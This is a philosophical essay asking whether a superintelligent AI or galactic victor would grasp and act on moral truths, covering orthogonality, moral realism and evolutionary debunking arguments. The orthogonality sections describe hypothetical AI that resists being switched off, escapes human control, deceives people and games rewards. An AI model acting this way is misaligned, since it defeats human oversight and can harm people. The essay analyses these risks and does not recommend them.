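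Swinburne can answer that an evil god is impossible. Such a god would know that cruelty is bad, so he would have some motivation to avoid it, and a perfectly free being would have no desire for cruelty to counteract that motivation. Law anticipates replies of this kind. Even if someone proved that an evil god is impossible, we could still ask whether the good in the world would be enough to rule him out without the proof. If it would, Law thinks, the evil in the world should be enough to rule out a good god.

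The two gods have the same power and knowledge, so the challenge shows how much depends on Swinburne's premises about motivation and freedom, even if theists can dispute whether the evidence is so symmetrical. An externalist can imagine an evil god who knows every moral truth and uses that knowledge to choose wrong acts. Many internalists can imagine him too, since they allow a stronger desire to outweigh a moral one. Only perfect freedom rules him out, and the victor does not have it. The commentator therefore cannot rule out an evil victor by pointing to how much the victor knows. This doesn't make an evil victor as likely as a good one, since the victor might also be indifferent to good and evil.

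### What a perfect being owes to others

Mark Murphy, a philosopher at Georgetown University, accepts that God is perfect but denies that a perfect being has to promote the welfare of its creatures. In *God's Own Ethics* (2017), he distinguishes reasons that justify an action from reasons that require it. The pleasure of a concert justifies going but does not require it, whereas a promise to meet a friend there does require it. Murphy thinks God has reasons that justify relieving suffering but none that require it.

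People usually explain differences in obligation by pointing to a shared duty and different circumstances. For example, everyone should keep their agreements, but Murphy has to teach at Georgetown and most people don't, because he agreed to. He thinks some differences between God's obligations and ours can't be explained this way. His main reason is that God is the source of whatever is good in creatures, and he finds it implausible that their goodness could constrain God.

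Swinburne replies in *Response to Papers Critiquing "God's Moral Goodness"* (2023) with Socrates's question from the *Euthyphro*. He thinks Murphy must answer that God's acts are good just because God does them. Swinburne argues that we can deny this without limiting God, because promoting the well-being of rational creatures is part of what "morally good" means. A morally good being with no duty to promote it would therefore be a contradiction, and omnipotence does not include the power to make contradictions true.

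But this settles only what we should call such a being. Murphy says that calling God "morally good" is only a metaphor, so he can accept Swinburne's definition and conclude that a perfect being need not be morally good in that sense. To refute him, Swinburne has to show that a perfect being would have decisive reason to promote our welfare.

Swinburne's appeal to responsibility supports this better. If a patient's life depends almost entirely on one doctor, that doctor has a stronger duty to be careful than one whose mistake would probably make no difference. Parents have duties to their children even though they play only a small part in causing them to exist. Swinburne concludes that God, who is wholly responsible for their existence, must have far greater duties.

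Murphy and Swinburne also disagree about natural selection. Murphy holds that God never intends evil, even though God chose natural selection as a way to produce rational animals and knew how much suffering it involved. Swinburne objects that God could have produced them without natural selection, so God did intend the suffering. He compares God to a man who treads on somebody's toes while fetching coffee, when he could have taken a clear route. The man probably does not *intend* to tread on the toes, since this does not help him get the coffee. But he shows very little concern for the other person, which is enough for Swinburne's purpose if a perfect being must care about its creatures.

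Murphy's main reason does not apply to the galactic victor, because the victor is not the source of all that is good in us. On Swinburne's principle, great power would increase the victor's responsibilities, especially towards any creatures it made. But even Swinburne's God may impose serious suffering on a child for the good of others, which human parents have no right to do. Swinburne adds that God must compensate anyone whose life would otherwise be bad on balance, after death if necessary. A victor that always acted well might therefore treat people in ways they would dread, and it might be unable to compensate them after death.

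### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012. His standard example is a superintelligence whose only final goal, the thing it wants for its own sake, is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns all available matter, including human beings, into paperclips. Bostrom claims that the machine's intelligence would not prevent it from having this goal, but he does not claim that anyone is likely to build it.

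The idea goes back to David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Believing that a glass contains water leads someone to reach for it only if they want to drink or want the water for something else. Hume thought that even a man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not necessarily reasoning badly. If Hume is right, learning that murder is wrong will move only an agent that already has a relevant desire, such as the desire to avoid wrongdoing.

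Bostrom does not need all of Hume's theory. As *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes him, it would be enough if an agent could have "standing desires of some sufficient, overriding strength". Moral beliefs could then motivate the agent by themselves and still be outweighed by its desire for paperclips. *The Domain of Orthogonality* quotes a further defence, which applies even if anyone who fully understands the moral facts *must* act on them. An agent might lack some faculty needed for that understanding but have its other abilities intact, and be superb at choosing means to its ends.

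So a realist can accept the orthogonality thesis, and to refute it she would need to rule out each of these possibilities. But the thesis implies little about what is probable. A paperclip-loving genius could be possible even if nearly every genius turns out kind, just as a coin can land on its edge but hardly ever does.

*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* defends the stronger claim that if people can build machines as intelligent as themselves, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for superintelligent machines. If so, we could not presume that a machine is moral because it is highly intelligent, and we would have to find out its goals directly. The paper also points out that scientists and mathematicians have had every sort of moral outlook. Human examples are weak evidence about machines, but they count against the idea that intelligence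 reliably makes people more moral.

The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that intelligence and moral sensitivity might nevertheless develop together. As Dung reports Railton's hypothesis, learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If he is right, engineers might struggle to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence.

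Dung replies that this shows at most that a superintelligence would be good at moral *reasoning*. It might give the best answers to questions about what it ought to do without wanting to act on them. This is a good reply if Railton is describing only a skill. But responding to a feature of a situation can also include being moved by it, as when someone sees a child fall and runs to help. If machines could not acquire general intelligence without also acquiring such responses, intelligence and goals would be connected.

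Whether knowing more makes a being act better depends partly on how learning works. Dung points out that engineers can train systems to maximise almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some game-playing programs have learned to collect points by moving in circles for ever instead of playing the game as intended. He admits that it might be harder to use an arbitrary reward to train a system for a wide range of real tasks than for one game.

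### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that people who fear superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses. According to Häggström, they reconstruct the case for fear from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon think the first premise concerns *general* intelligence, the whole range of human abilities at a higher level, while the second is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has.

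General intelligence includes the ability to think about ethics. Müller and Cannon therefore expect a machine better than humans at everything to realize that making paperclips does not justify killing many people. A machine that could not think about ethics would lack general intelligence, and they doubt that it would escape our control.

Müller and Cannon imagine a machine whose goal is to win at Go. The pessimists expect it to realise that it cannot win if somebody switches it off, and perhaps that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, other things being equal. It seems arbitrary to assume that the machine could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

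Häggström answers that the machine could consider the claim about promises, but that intelligence involves rejecting false claims as well as accepting true ones. A cleverer machine would be less likely to believe, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "wins more games of Go", the claim about promises is false, and the machine will reject it.

A moral realist will say that what counts as "better" does not depend on the machine's goal. Häggström considers this objection using two definitions, one based on the Ten Commandments and the other on total pleasure minus suffering. The machine could agree that killing everyone would break the commandments or reduce the total, and still do it because it cares about Go. The same is true if "better" refers to an objective moral fact that no definition captures. So distinguishing two meanings of "intelligence" does not rescue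 Müller and Cannon's conclusion, because they still need a reason to think the machine would care about what is better in the realist's sense.

Häggström argues that an agent deciding whether to change its goal has to judge the change by some standard, and the only one it has is the goal it already holds. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead will pick whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will usually be the one it has. He allows exceptions. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy all the maximiser's paperclips unless it rewrites its goal, and promise it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it complies. The maximiser would then adopt the new goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

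The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine could not see past its narrow aim. Häggström replied that if a machine stopped maximising paperclips for moral reasons, that had never been its real goal. The real goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. This reply would make it true by definition that goals are stable, since he could redescribe any change of heart this way. Häggström later conceded that his reasoning is slightly circular, because he assumes that stable goals of this kind are possible, which strong moral realists would deny.

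There are also positions between the two extremes. Häggström credits the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with suggesting that we think of a reflective machine's goals as moving over time and ask where they could settle. Under the orthogonality thesis, they could settle almost anywhere, while under the Tall Order they would all end up at the moral truth. They might instead settle at one of a limited number of places, some good and some terrible. The victor's final goals would then depend on its initial ones, and we could not predict them from its intelligence alone.

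### How probable is a moral superintelligence?

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, challenged the thesis in 2023 with an example from Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. The blogger thinks a fully rational person would drop this attitude, and that a being far cleverer than any human would similarly see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

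The man does seem irrational, but he already cares about pain on the other six days, so someone could reason with him by pointing out that Tuesday's pain is just like Monday's. The paperclip maximiser may have no such concern to extend. The example is therefore a problem for the view that no basic preference can be irrational, but it does not show that intelligence alone would produce concern for others.

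The blogger also argues that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would know mathematics. Since mathematics is not about physical things, the machine could learn non-natural moral truths too. The comparison makes it more plausible that the machine would learn them, but it would need mathematics to build weapons and may not need moral truths for anything. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom the blogger quotes, finds it odd that a machine might master human moral philosophy to deceive us and never use it to question its own aim. That is odd, but to deceive people the machine only needs to know what they believe about morality, not which of their beliefs are true.

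The blogger gives moral realism an 85 per cent chance of being true. He then appeals to a wager, arguing that if realism is false, nothing matters, so it would not be bad if everyone died. He gives this reasoning a 50 per cent chance of being right, multiplies the remaining 15 per cent by 50 per cent to get 7.5 per cent, and concludes that there is "still a 92.5% chance that moral realism is true".

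That conclusion is mistaken. If the 50 per cent is the chance that the wager works *given* that realism is false, then 92.5 per cent is the probability that either realism is true or the wager works, and calculating it requires no assumption of independence. The probability of realism is still 85 per cent. The wager also doesn't help predict what a machine will do, since if nothing matters, that will not make a machine kinder.

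The blogger puts the orthogonality thesis at "near 50%", and he seems to mean that there is roughly an even chance that a superintelligence would abandon bad goals. Suppose that it would do so only if realism is true, it learns the moral truth, the truth moves it, and nothing outweighs this. If P(R) is the probability of realism and *a*, *b* and *c* are the probabilities of the three further conditions, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, then

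P(moral) = P(R) × *a* × *b* × *c*.

If P(R) is 0.85, an even chance of a moral superintelligence requires *a* × *b* × *c* to be about 0.59, or roughly 84 per cent for each condition if they are equally likely. If each condition is only 70 per cent likely, the chance of a moral superintelligence falls to about 29 per cent.

Each probability in this calculation already takes the earlier conditions into account, so the calculation doesn't assume that the conditions are independent. Estimating the probabilities separately and then multiplying them would assume independence, and realism and internalism are probably not independent. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism and 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. The figures alone allow an overlap of anywhere from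 about 7 to 41 per cent, but Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would put it below 27. The survey shows that accepting realism is a poor guide to whether someone also accepts internalism, though the share of philosophers who hold a view is not the probability that it is true.

The blogger adds that anyone who was 99 per cent sure that AI would kill everyone should now be only about 50 per cent sure. This follows if that person had assumed that the orthogonality thesis was true, and if a moral machine would pose no danger. But he also accepts that a moral machine would kill us if our deaths were objectively for the best. If a moral machine had a one in five chance of killing us, the total risk would be about 60 per cent.

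### Would powerful people converge on the good?

The victor might also be a human, or a small group of people with superintelligent advisers. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. They call this "WAM-convergence", for widespread, accurate and motivational. If it were likely, even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing an excellent future. They report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this.

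MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely. They argue elsewhere that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Powerful people would therefore have to aim at the good quite precisely, and they would have to want to do what is best *whatever it turns out to be*. Alice, for example, may help the poor because she thinks it best, but be so attached to helping them that she would carry on even if she learned that something else was better. Her attachment is admirable, but it would not lead her to correct her own mistakes.

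If realism is true, people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the true morality to strike most people as weird and even alien. If internalism is true, people who suspect that a moral truth would move them to give up what they want may choose not to learn it, perhaps as some people avoid lectures about charity. If externalism is true, they may learn it and carry on as before, like people who agree that they ought to give to charity but don't. A dictator could do either, and nobody could make him listen or act. This argument would be much weaker if the true morality turned out to be close to common sense, because most people would then have to give up less to obey it.

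Anti-realism does not help the optimist. If what is good depends on what each person would want after ideal reflection, people who start with different values may still want different things afterward. Even two people who both concluded that only pleasure matters might disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer to fill the galaxies with. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that shared human preferences are precise enough to settle such questions.

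Superintelligent advisers might not overcome these obstacles, because politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims, not whether the aims are mistaken. Someone may also suspect that after endless reflection she would think the money for her partner's birthday present should go to strangers, and buy the present anyway. Advisers could explain their reasoning, but MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to persuading a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy matters.

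Wealth may not make powerful people much more generous either. Most people can enjoy spending only so much on themselves, yet MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year. That is about 6 per cent of the $800 billion a year that their wealth of about $16 trillion would yield at a 5 per cent return. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this as weak evidence, and add that some selfish desires, such as a desire to own as many galaxies as possible, have no obvious limit.

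Present moral agreement and past moral progress are weak evidence that a being that knows more would act better. Forethought's essay compares present agreement to two people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot. They are still close together, but a small difference in direction would leave them far apart after a hundred miles. People shaped by modern values will also naturally think that history has been moving in the right direction. And much past progress came from groups who protested on their own behalf, which chickens in factory farms cannot do.

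All this evidence comes from people who have reflected very little by the standards of a superintelligence. An optimist can fairly say that their reluctance comes from ignorance and that more reflection would remove it. But they would first have to want to reflect, and to let the results change what they do. Advisers can suggest this to a powerful person but can't force it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are not wholly pessimistic. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be, and now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent. They also think that if humans would converge on the good, aliens and AIs probably would too, because something about the world itself would have to explain why such different people came to agree. That would be a reason for optimism about an AI that won power. But they think concentrated power makes a good outcome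 less likely, because a small group is less likely than a large one to include anyone who holds the right moral view.

Even if future agents converged on the moral truth, some people might not like the result. A comment in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must have recognisably human values, with the view that a great future must be radically different from humanity today. People who hold the first view might find a future run by AI successors empty of what they care about, even if the successors had reflected on morality at length and did nothing offensive.

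### A dilemma for internalists

Internalism seemed to be the commentator's best hope. Suppose the victor says that killing is wrong, gives flawless arguments for this, and then kills everyone without hesitation. A strong internalist will deny that the victor, like any other amoralist, was making a genuine moral judgment, a reply Dung calls "not comforting".

On Dung's reading, internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what intelligence will cause. If a club counts people as members only once they have paid the fee, it follows that all members have paid, but not that anyone who walks into the building will pay.

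The internalist must therefore choose what moral knowledge includes. If it includes being moved to act rightly, we have no reason to think that a superintelligence would acquire it. An unmoved victor could understand physics, strategy and human psychology perfectly and still lack it. If moral knowledge means only the ability to say which acts are right and explain why, a superintelligence would very probably acquire it, but this would not necessarily affect its behaviour.

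She could avoid the choice by showing that an agent cannot become very intelligent without coming to care about morality. That would be a discovery about minds, of the kind Railton's hypothesis suggests, and it could not be derived from a definition of "moral judgment". Or she could say that moral judgments move only agents who are practically rational, and that the unmoved victor is irrational. Kantians, who think reason itself commits every agent to morality, would agree. But the victor can be irrational in this sense and still excel at predicting its enemies and building weapons, the abilities that won it the galaxy.

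## If moral facts exist, what would lead the powerful to them?

People who ask whether a brilliant victor would care about the moral truth usually assume that it would know that truth, which also needs explaining. The victor could locate its rivals' fleets because ships give off heat that affects instruments. If destroying those fleets was wrong, it is much harder to explain how the victor could have detected the wrongness.

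The problem is worst for non-naturalists. Schechter's *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics* calls a strong version of their view robust moral realism. Natural events presumably have only natural causes, so non-natural moral facts would cause nothing in the natural world. They would not have helped anyone win the galaxy or caused the winner's moral beliefs.

Realism supplies an independent standard that the victor could meet, which may seem to help the commentator, but the victor could also be wrong about that standard. If moral facts cause nothing, it is unclear how the victor could do better than guess. A sceptic who accepts this kind of realism can therefore press the might-makes-right objection harder than one who rejects it.

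### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The American philosopher Sharon Street raised a problem of this kind about human beings. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) begins with the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. A creature that treated danger as a reason to approach would soon die without passing on its values. Most people think that their own survival is worth promoting, that they owe more to their children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. We would expect selection to produce these values, and chimpanzees seem to share some of them.

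Evolution influenced our moral beliefs indirectly. Street thinks our ancestors inherited unreflective tendencies to feel that certain responses were called for, rather than beliefs such as that favours should be returned, and that these tendencies shaped the judgments people later put into words. If we had evolved more like lions, males would often have felt that they should kill another male's young, and females would not have resented it for long. Our considered moral beliefs would presumably have been very different too.

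Realists must say whether selection has anything to do with the moral truths. If it does not, Street argues, forming moral beliefs under its influence is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. There are a huge number of possible moral codes, so if selection pushed us towards one of them whether or not it was true, most of our moral beliefs are probably false.

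A realist may answer that people have spent thousands of years thinking about their values and correcting them. Street agrees that reflection has changed our values a great deal. But people can assess some of their values only by relying on other values, and if nearly all of them came from the same unreliable source, checking them against one another will not bring anyone closer to the truth.

If realists say instead that there is a connection, the obvious one is that our ancestors survived partly because they could grasp moral truths, just as they survived partly because they could see predators. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. She thinks a rival hypothesis, her "adaptive link account", is better. According to this account, moral judgments helped our ancestors because of the behaviour they led to, whether or not the judgments were true. Parents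 who thought they should feed their children usually fed them, and more of those children lived.

The rival hypothesis is simpler, because it does not mention moral truths. It is also clearer, because the tracking account has to explain why noticing non-natural moral truths would help a creature survive, when they can't injure it the way a fire can. And the rival hypothesis explains mistakes as well as successes. People strongly tend to think that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of their own group. Selection could have produced this tendency if favouring the group usually meant helping relatives and people likely to return the help. The tracking account can't explain it, because outsiders presumably do not deserve worse treatment.

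A realist might also say that moral insight is a by-product of some other ability. Some people are good at astrophysics, for example, though nobody thinks that selection favoured our ancestors for that skill. Street replies that grasping independent moral truths would be a complicated, specialised ability, like sight, and that such abilities do not appear by accident. If the underlying ability was already a simple form of moral insight, realists still have to explain how that arose.

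Street admits that her evolutionary claims are speculative. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether they are credible, and Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account all fail. But Schechter thinks the problem would remain without the evolutionary claims. Robust realists believe that our moral beliefs are mostly true, that these beliefs do not make the moral facts what they are, and that the moral facts do not cause the beliefs. Unless something else connects the beliefs to the facts, it is a remarkable coincidence that they match.

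### From human beings to any powerful agent

Street's argument is about evolved human beings, so applying it to machines or galactic conquerors needs separate support. Schechter's version is easier to extend because it depends on the lack of any explanation for moral reliability rather than on one particular history.

If engineers trained the victor by rewarding behaviour they approved of, the rewards depended on what the engineers *believed* was right. Training could pass on moral truths that the engineers already knew, but Street's dilemma applies to the engineers too, and the machine might have learned only to please them. The victor's values might instead have taken their final form in war, because agents with other values lost. If ruthless agents tend to win, ruthlessness will spread whether or not it is wrong.

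The extended argument has a different conclusion from the original. Street thinks it far-fetched that most human moral beliefs are false, so she rejects the realism that seems to imply it. But it is not far-fetched that most of the galactic victor's moral beliefs are false. Realists can accept this without giving up their realism, as long as they can explain why humans are in a better position than the victor.

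The extension is weakest for a victor very unlike an evolved animal. A machine might discover branches of mathematics that nobody rewarded it for knowing, which would show that it can reason well beyond what its training selected for. Perhaps it would reach moral truths in the same way. But as Street points out, moral reasoning has to start from some values, and the machine's starting values came from its training.

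### Two theories and one winner

Suppose exactly one of two moral theories is true. The first permits a ruler to destroy weaker civilisations to make room for its own, and the second forbids it. We give each a 50 per cent probability, then learn that the victor believes the first. How much should this change these probabilities?

Call the theories T<sub>1</sub> and T<sub>2</sub>, and let B be the fact that the victor believes T<sub>1</sub>. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence,

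P(T<sub>1</sub> | B) = P(B | T<sub>1</sub>) × 0.5 / [P(B | T<sub>1</sub>) × 0.5 + P(B | T<sub>2</sub>) × 0.5].

If the victor formed its belief without regard to the truth, B is equally probable whichever theory is true. The two probabilities cancel, so the answer stays at 50 per cent. The victor's confidence and the number of rivals it defeated make no difference.

Suppose agents like the victor are right about such questions 80 per cent of the time, whichever theory is true. Then P(B | T<sub>1</sub>) is 0.8 and P(B | T<sub>2</sub>) is 0.2, so the probability of the first theory rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80 per cent.

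The words "whichever theory is true" are essential. Suppose 80 per cent of conquerors believe the first theory because it suits them. Their belief is no evidence for the theory, because they would be just as likely to believe it if it were false. This holds even if the theory is true, in which case 80 per cent of conquerors are right and an admirer could cite that figure as their success rate.

The commentator and the sceptic can agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what could justify the figure of 80 per cent. We can test a thermometer by putting it in melting ice, because we already know the temperature there. To test the victor's moral beliefs in this way, we would need moral questions whose answers we already know. If it agreed with us about torture and promises, we would have some reason to trust it on harder questions, but we would be trusting it because it shares our moral beliefs,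 not because it won. And if we were confident that destroying civilisations is wrong, its belief in the first theory would be a reason to trust it less.

### Third factors

Some non-naturalists think they can explain why moral beliefs are reliable without supposing that moral facts cause them. Two clocks can show the same time because someone set both by the same bell, even though neither affects the other. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, offers an evolutionary explanation of this kind and calls it a pre-established harmony, Leibniz's term for the agreement between mind and body.

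In Schechter's summary of Enoch's proposal, selection made our ancestors more likely to believe that behaviour which promoted their survival was good. Survival usually is good, so these beliefs were usually true. Philosophers call the fact that a behaviour promotes survival a "third factor", because it helps both to cause the belief that the behaviour is good and to make the behaviour good.

Skarsaune's *Darwin and Moral Realism* uses pleasure and pain as the third factor. Creatures that enjoyed nourishing food, sex and their children's welfare pursued these things more eagerly and left more offspring. People came to value what they enjoyed. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, then by making us enjoy these things, selection both made them good for us and led us to value them. It therefore did not have to track values that already existed.

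Street argued that realists cannot appeal to pain in this way, because a sensation counts as pain only if the creature dislikes it, which makes its badness depend on the creature's attitudes. Skarsaune answers that realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit never denied this. They think value is independent of our *beliefs* about value, but not of the likes and dislikes that make experiences pleasant or painful.

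Erik Wielenberg's third factor is a set of mental faculties, including reason. Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* explains that these faculties evolved because they helped creatures survive. It adds that philosophers widely agree that if there are any rights, creatures with certain faculties have them. The same faculties lead creatures to believe they have rights, so if there are rights, the creatures that believe they have them are generally correct.

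Each account assumes a moral truth. Enoch assumes that survival is usually good, Skarsaune that pleasure is, and Wielenberg that certain faculties give their owners rights. Critics object that these accounts assume what realists were supposed to defend. Schechter thinks the assumption is legitimate, because realists have to explain why moral beliefs are reliable, not prove that they are. Biologists similarly rely on their eyesight when they study how eyesight came to be reliable. But he thinks the survival account may not explain why the things selection promotes should be good.

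Skarsaune ingeniously reduces his reliance on the assumption that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad by considering both possibilities. If the assumption is true, his account explains why natural selection did not lead us too far astray. If it is false, many or most of our evaluative beliefs are false, including the belief that it is better to have root-canal surgery with an anaesthetic than without one. Realists can accept both conditionals. These don't settle whether the assumption is true, but Skarsaune aims only to show that realism has no absurd consequences.

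The commentator needs more than this, because he wants to raise his confidence in a disputed moral claim from 50 to 80 per cent and can't do so by assuming the answer. Suppose the victor believes that perfect spheres are the highest good. An admirer can say that spheres are good and that the victor's makers rewarded it for valuing them, so it is no coincidence that its belief is true. This argument has the same form as Enoch's account. We reject it because we think that survival is good and spheres are not, but anyone who can tell which things are good can assess the victor's beliefs without asking how it acquired them.

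The accounts also differ in how well they fit an agent with a very different origin. The Evangelical Philosophical Society's *The Contingency Problem* quotes Darwin's remark that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Selection would have encouraged both us and these bee-like people to value behaviour that promotes survival, so Enoch's account seems to apply to both. But we disagree with them about killing brothers, so at least one side is badly wrong about something important. The account implies that both sides have some true beliefs, but it doesn't determine which is right where they differ.

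Skarsaune's account applies only to agents that feel pleasure and pain. A machine without feelings could have learned its values from rewards that it did not enjoy. Even if the victor enjoyed its conquests, the account would show only that the conquests were good *for the victor*, because Skarsaune's assumption is explicitly about the person who has the experience. The victor could know that its conquests were good for it without knowing that anyone else's pain matters.

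Wielenberg's account is the easiest to extend to other kinds of agents, since any conqueror clever enough to defeat its rivals can presumably reason. If the ability to reason confers rights, the conqueror has rights and may believe that it does. But to act well, it must also believe that *we* have them. It might conclude that rights depend on abilities it has and we lack, as people have often concluded about animals.

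### "If the moral facts had been different"

The sceptic might say, more simply, that the victor would have believed the same things even if the moral facts had been different. A stopped clock is no use for telling the time because it would show noon even at three o'clock.

But many realists think that the basic moral truths are necessary, like the truths of arithmetic. If they are right and cruelty for fun is wrong, there is no possible situation in which it is permissible, whatever the victor believes. The clock is different, because we can describe what it would show at three o'clock, and it might have been three o'clock. On the usual interpretation, any claim about what would happen in an impossible situation is trivially true, so no one who believes a necessary truth can fail the sceptic's test.

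Justin Clarke-Doane uses this point to defend realism. According to Schechter, he argues that learning where our beliefs came from should lead us to give them up only if it casts doubt on their safety or sensitivity. Beliefs are safe if we could not easily have had false ones. They are sensitive if they would have been different had the truth been different. If our basic moral beliefs are true, they are necessarily true, so they are automatically sensitive. And if evolution made them almost inevitable, we could not easily have had other beliefs, so they are also safe.

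Schechter thinks this makes it much too easy to defend any belief that is necessarily true and hard to avoid. Imagine a factory whose machine can print only one message for fortune cookies, "1,009 is a prime number", which the owner chose because he liked the look of it. The number 1,009 is necessarily prime, and the machine could not easily have printed anything else, so by these tests the message is both safe and sensitive. Yet a diner who doesn't know whether 1,009 is prime learns nothing from the cookie once she hears how the owner chose the message.

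The diner doesn't know whether 1,009 is prime, so she can ask how strongly to expect this message if it is, and how strongly if it isn't, without imagining a world in which arithmetic is different. Both expectations are the same, so the message is no evidence. The two-theory example works in the same way. P(B | T<sub>2</sub>) is how strongly we should expect the victor to hold its belief if the second theory turns out to be true. Someone who doesn't know which theory is true can sensibly ask this, even if the false one could not possibly have been true. So the sceptic can give up the disputed test and still ask why the victor should be any more likely to hold its belief if that belief is true.

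Realists can reply that mathematical facts presumably cause nothing either, yet hardly anyone concludes that mathematicians are guessing. Schechter takes this as a sign that the challenge must have some answer. But the victor needed mathematics to build its weapons, so mathematical mistakes would have seriously held it back. To use the comparison, the commentator has to show that moral mistakes would also have held the victor back or taught it something.

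### Moral facts that cause things

Naturalists have more to offer him here, because they think moral facts are natural facts, which can be causes. Gilbert Harman challenged this idea in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). A physicist who sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber may believe that a proton has just passed through it, and the best explanation of her belief includes the proton. Someone who sees children setting fire to a cat will immediately believe that the children are doing wrong. Harman thought we could explain that belief by mentioning only the burning cat and the observer's psychology and upbringing, so the wrongness seems unnecessary to the explanation.

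Harman questions whether we are justified in believing in moral facts at all. Enoch replies that we can be justified in believing in facts that don't explain anything, because nobody can seriously deliberate about what to do without assuming that there is an answer. This would show at most that there are answers, so the victor might still have missed them.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied that people often do use moral facts to explain events. A historian might naturally say that Hitler's moral depravity helps to explain why he started a world war, or that widespread opposition to slavery appeared in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries partly because slavery in Europe and North America was then particularly bad.

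Schechter thinks that non-naturalists can't use such examples, and must instead say that Hitler's racism, paranoia and megalomania caused the war, and that the suffering of slaves caused the opposition to slavery. Naturalists can accept these explanations and keep their moral ones. If water is H2O, someone who says that H2O put out the fire does not deny that water did. Similarly, if depravity consists in traits like Hitler's, then his traits and his depravity are not rival explanations.

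But what would lead the victor to identify the right natural facts as the moral ones? Street raises this problem for naturalists. Suppose goodness is identical with some natural property, such as the satisfaction of preferences. People work out which property by relying on their existing moral judgments, which selection has also shaped. The victor may be able to measure our suffering precisely and still identify goodness with some other property, such as roundness.

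In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton described a process that might improve a society's morality even if nobody starts with any moral insight. He took what is morally right to be, roughly, what people would approve of if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally. Suppose a society ignores its miners' interests. The miners become discontented, and some strike or riot. To restore order, the mine owners grant safer conditions, and the next generation grows up thinking miners are entitled to them. The unrest has acted as feedback, moving the society's norms a little closer to counting everyone's interests. Railton thought the process could fail, since repression or ideology may keep discontented people quiet for a long time.

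### Why slavery ended

Joshua Cohen made a similar argument about slavery in *The Arc of the Moral Universe* (1997). According to a review of his later collection, *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, he argued that slavery was unjust because it conflicted with the slaves' interests in material well-being, autonomy and dignity, and that the same conflict made it harder to preserve. Slaves resisted in ways that cost their owners a great deal, and other people came to oppose slavery on moral grounds. The injustice of slavery therefore helps explain why it ended.

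In *Moral Facts and Best Explanations* (2001), Brian Leiter objected that explanations of this kind don't need to cite the injustice of slavery. The slaves wanted food, rest, freedom and respect, and they resisted when they could. Each side's interests, and its power to pursue them, explain the same events, and calling slavery unjust doesn't help a historian predict or understand anything further.

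Cohen can answer that those interests are exactly what made slavery unjust, so anyone who cites them has cited the injustice, just as anyone who cites H2O has cited water. This answer has some force, but it requires a closer link between injustice and resistance than there is. Bank robbers also have interests in comfort and freedom, and they resist arrest and try to escape from prison even when their punishment is fair. A baby whose parents neglect it suffers a serious injustice but cannot organise any resistance. People resist when something frustrates their interests and they have the means to fight it. Injustice often frustrates people's interests, but fair treatment can too.

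Cohen's other route, moral opposition, is closer to what the commentator wants, because many abolitionists had never been slaves and had nothing to gain. They opposed slavery because they thought it was unjust, and that belief clearly had effects. Whether the injustice itself caused the belief is the same question Harman raises about the burning cat. A critic will say that the slaves' visible suffering and the abolitionists' sympathy and religion are enough to explain the belief.

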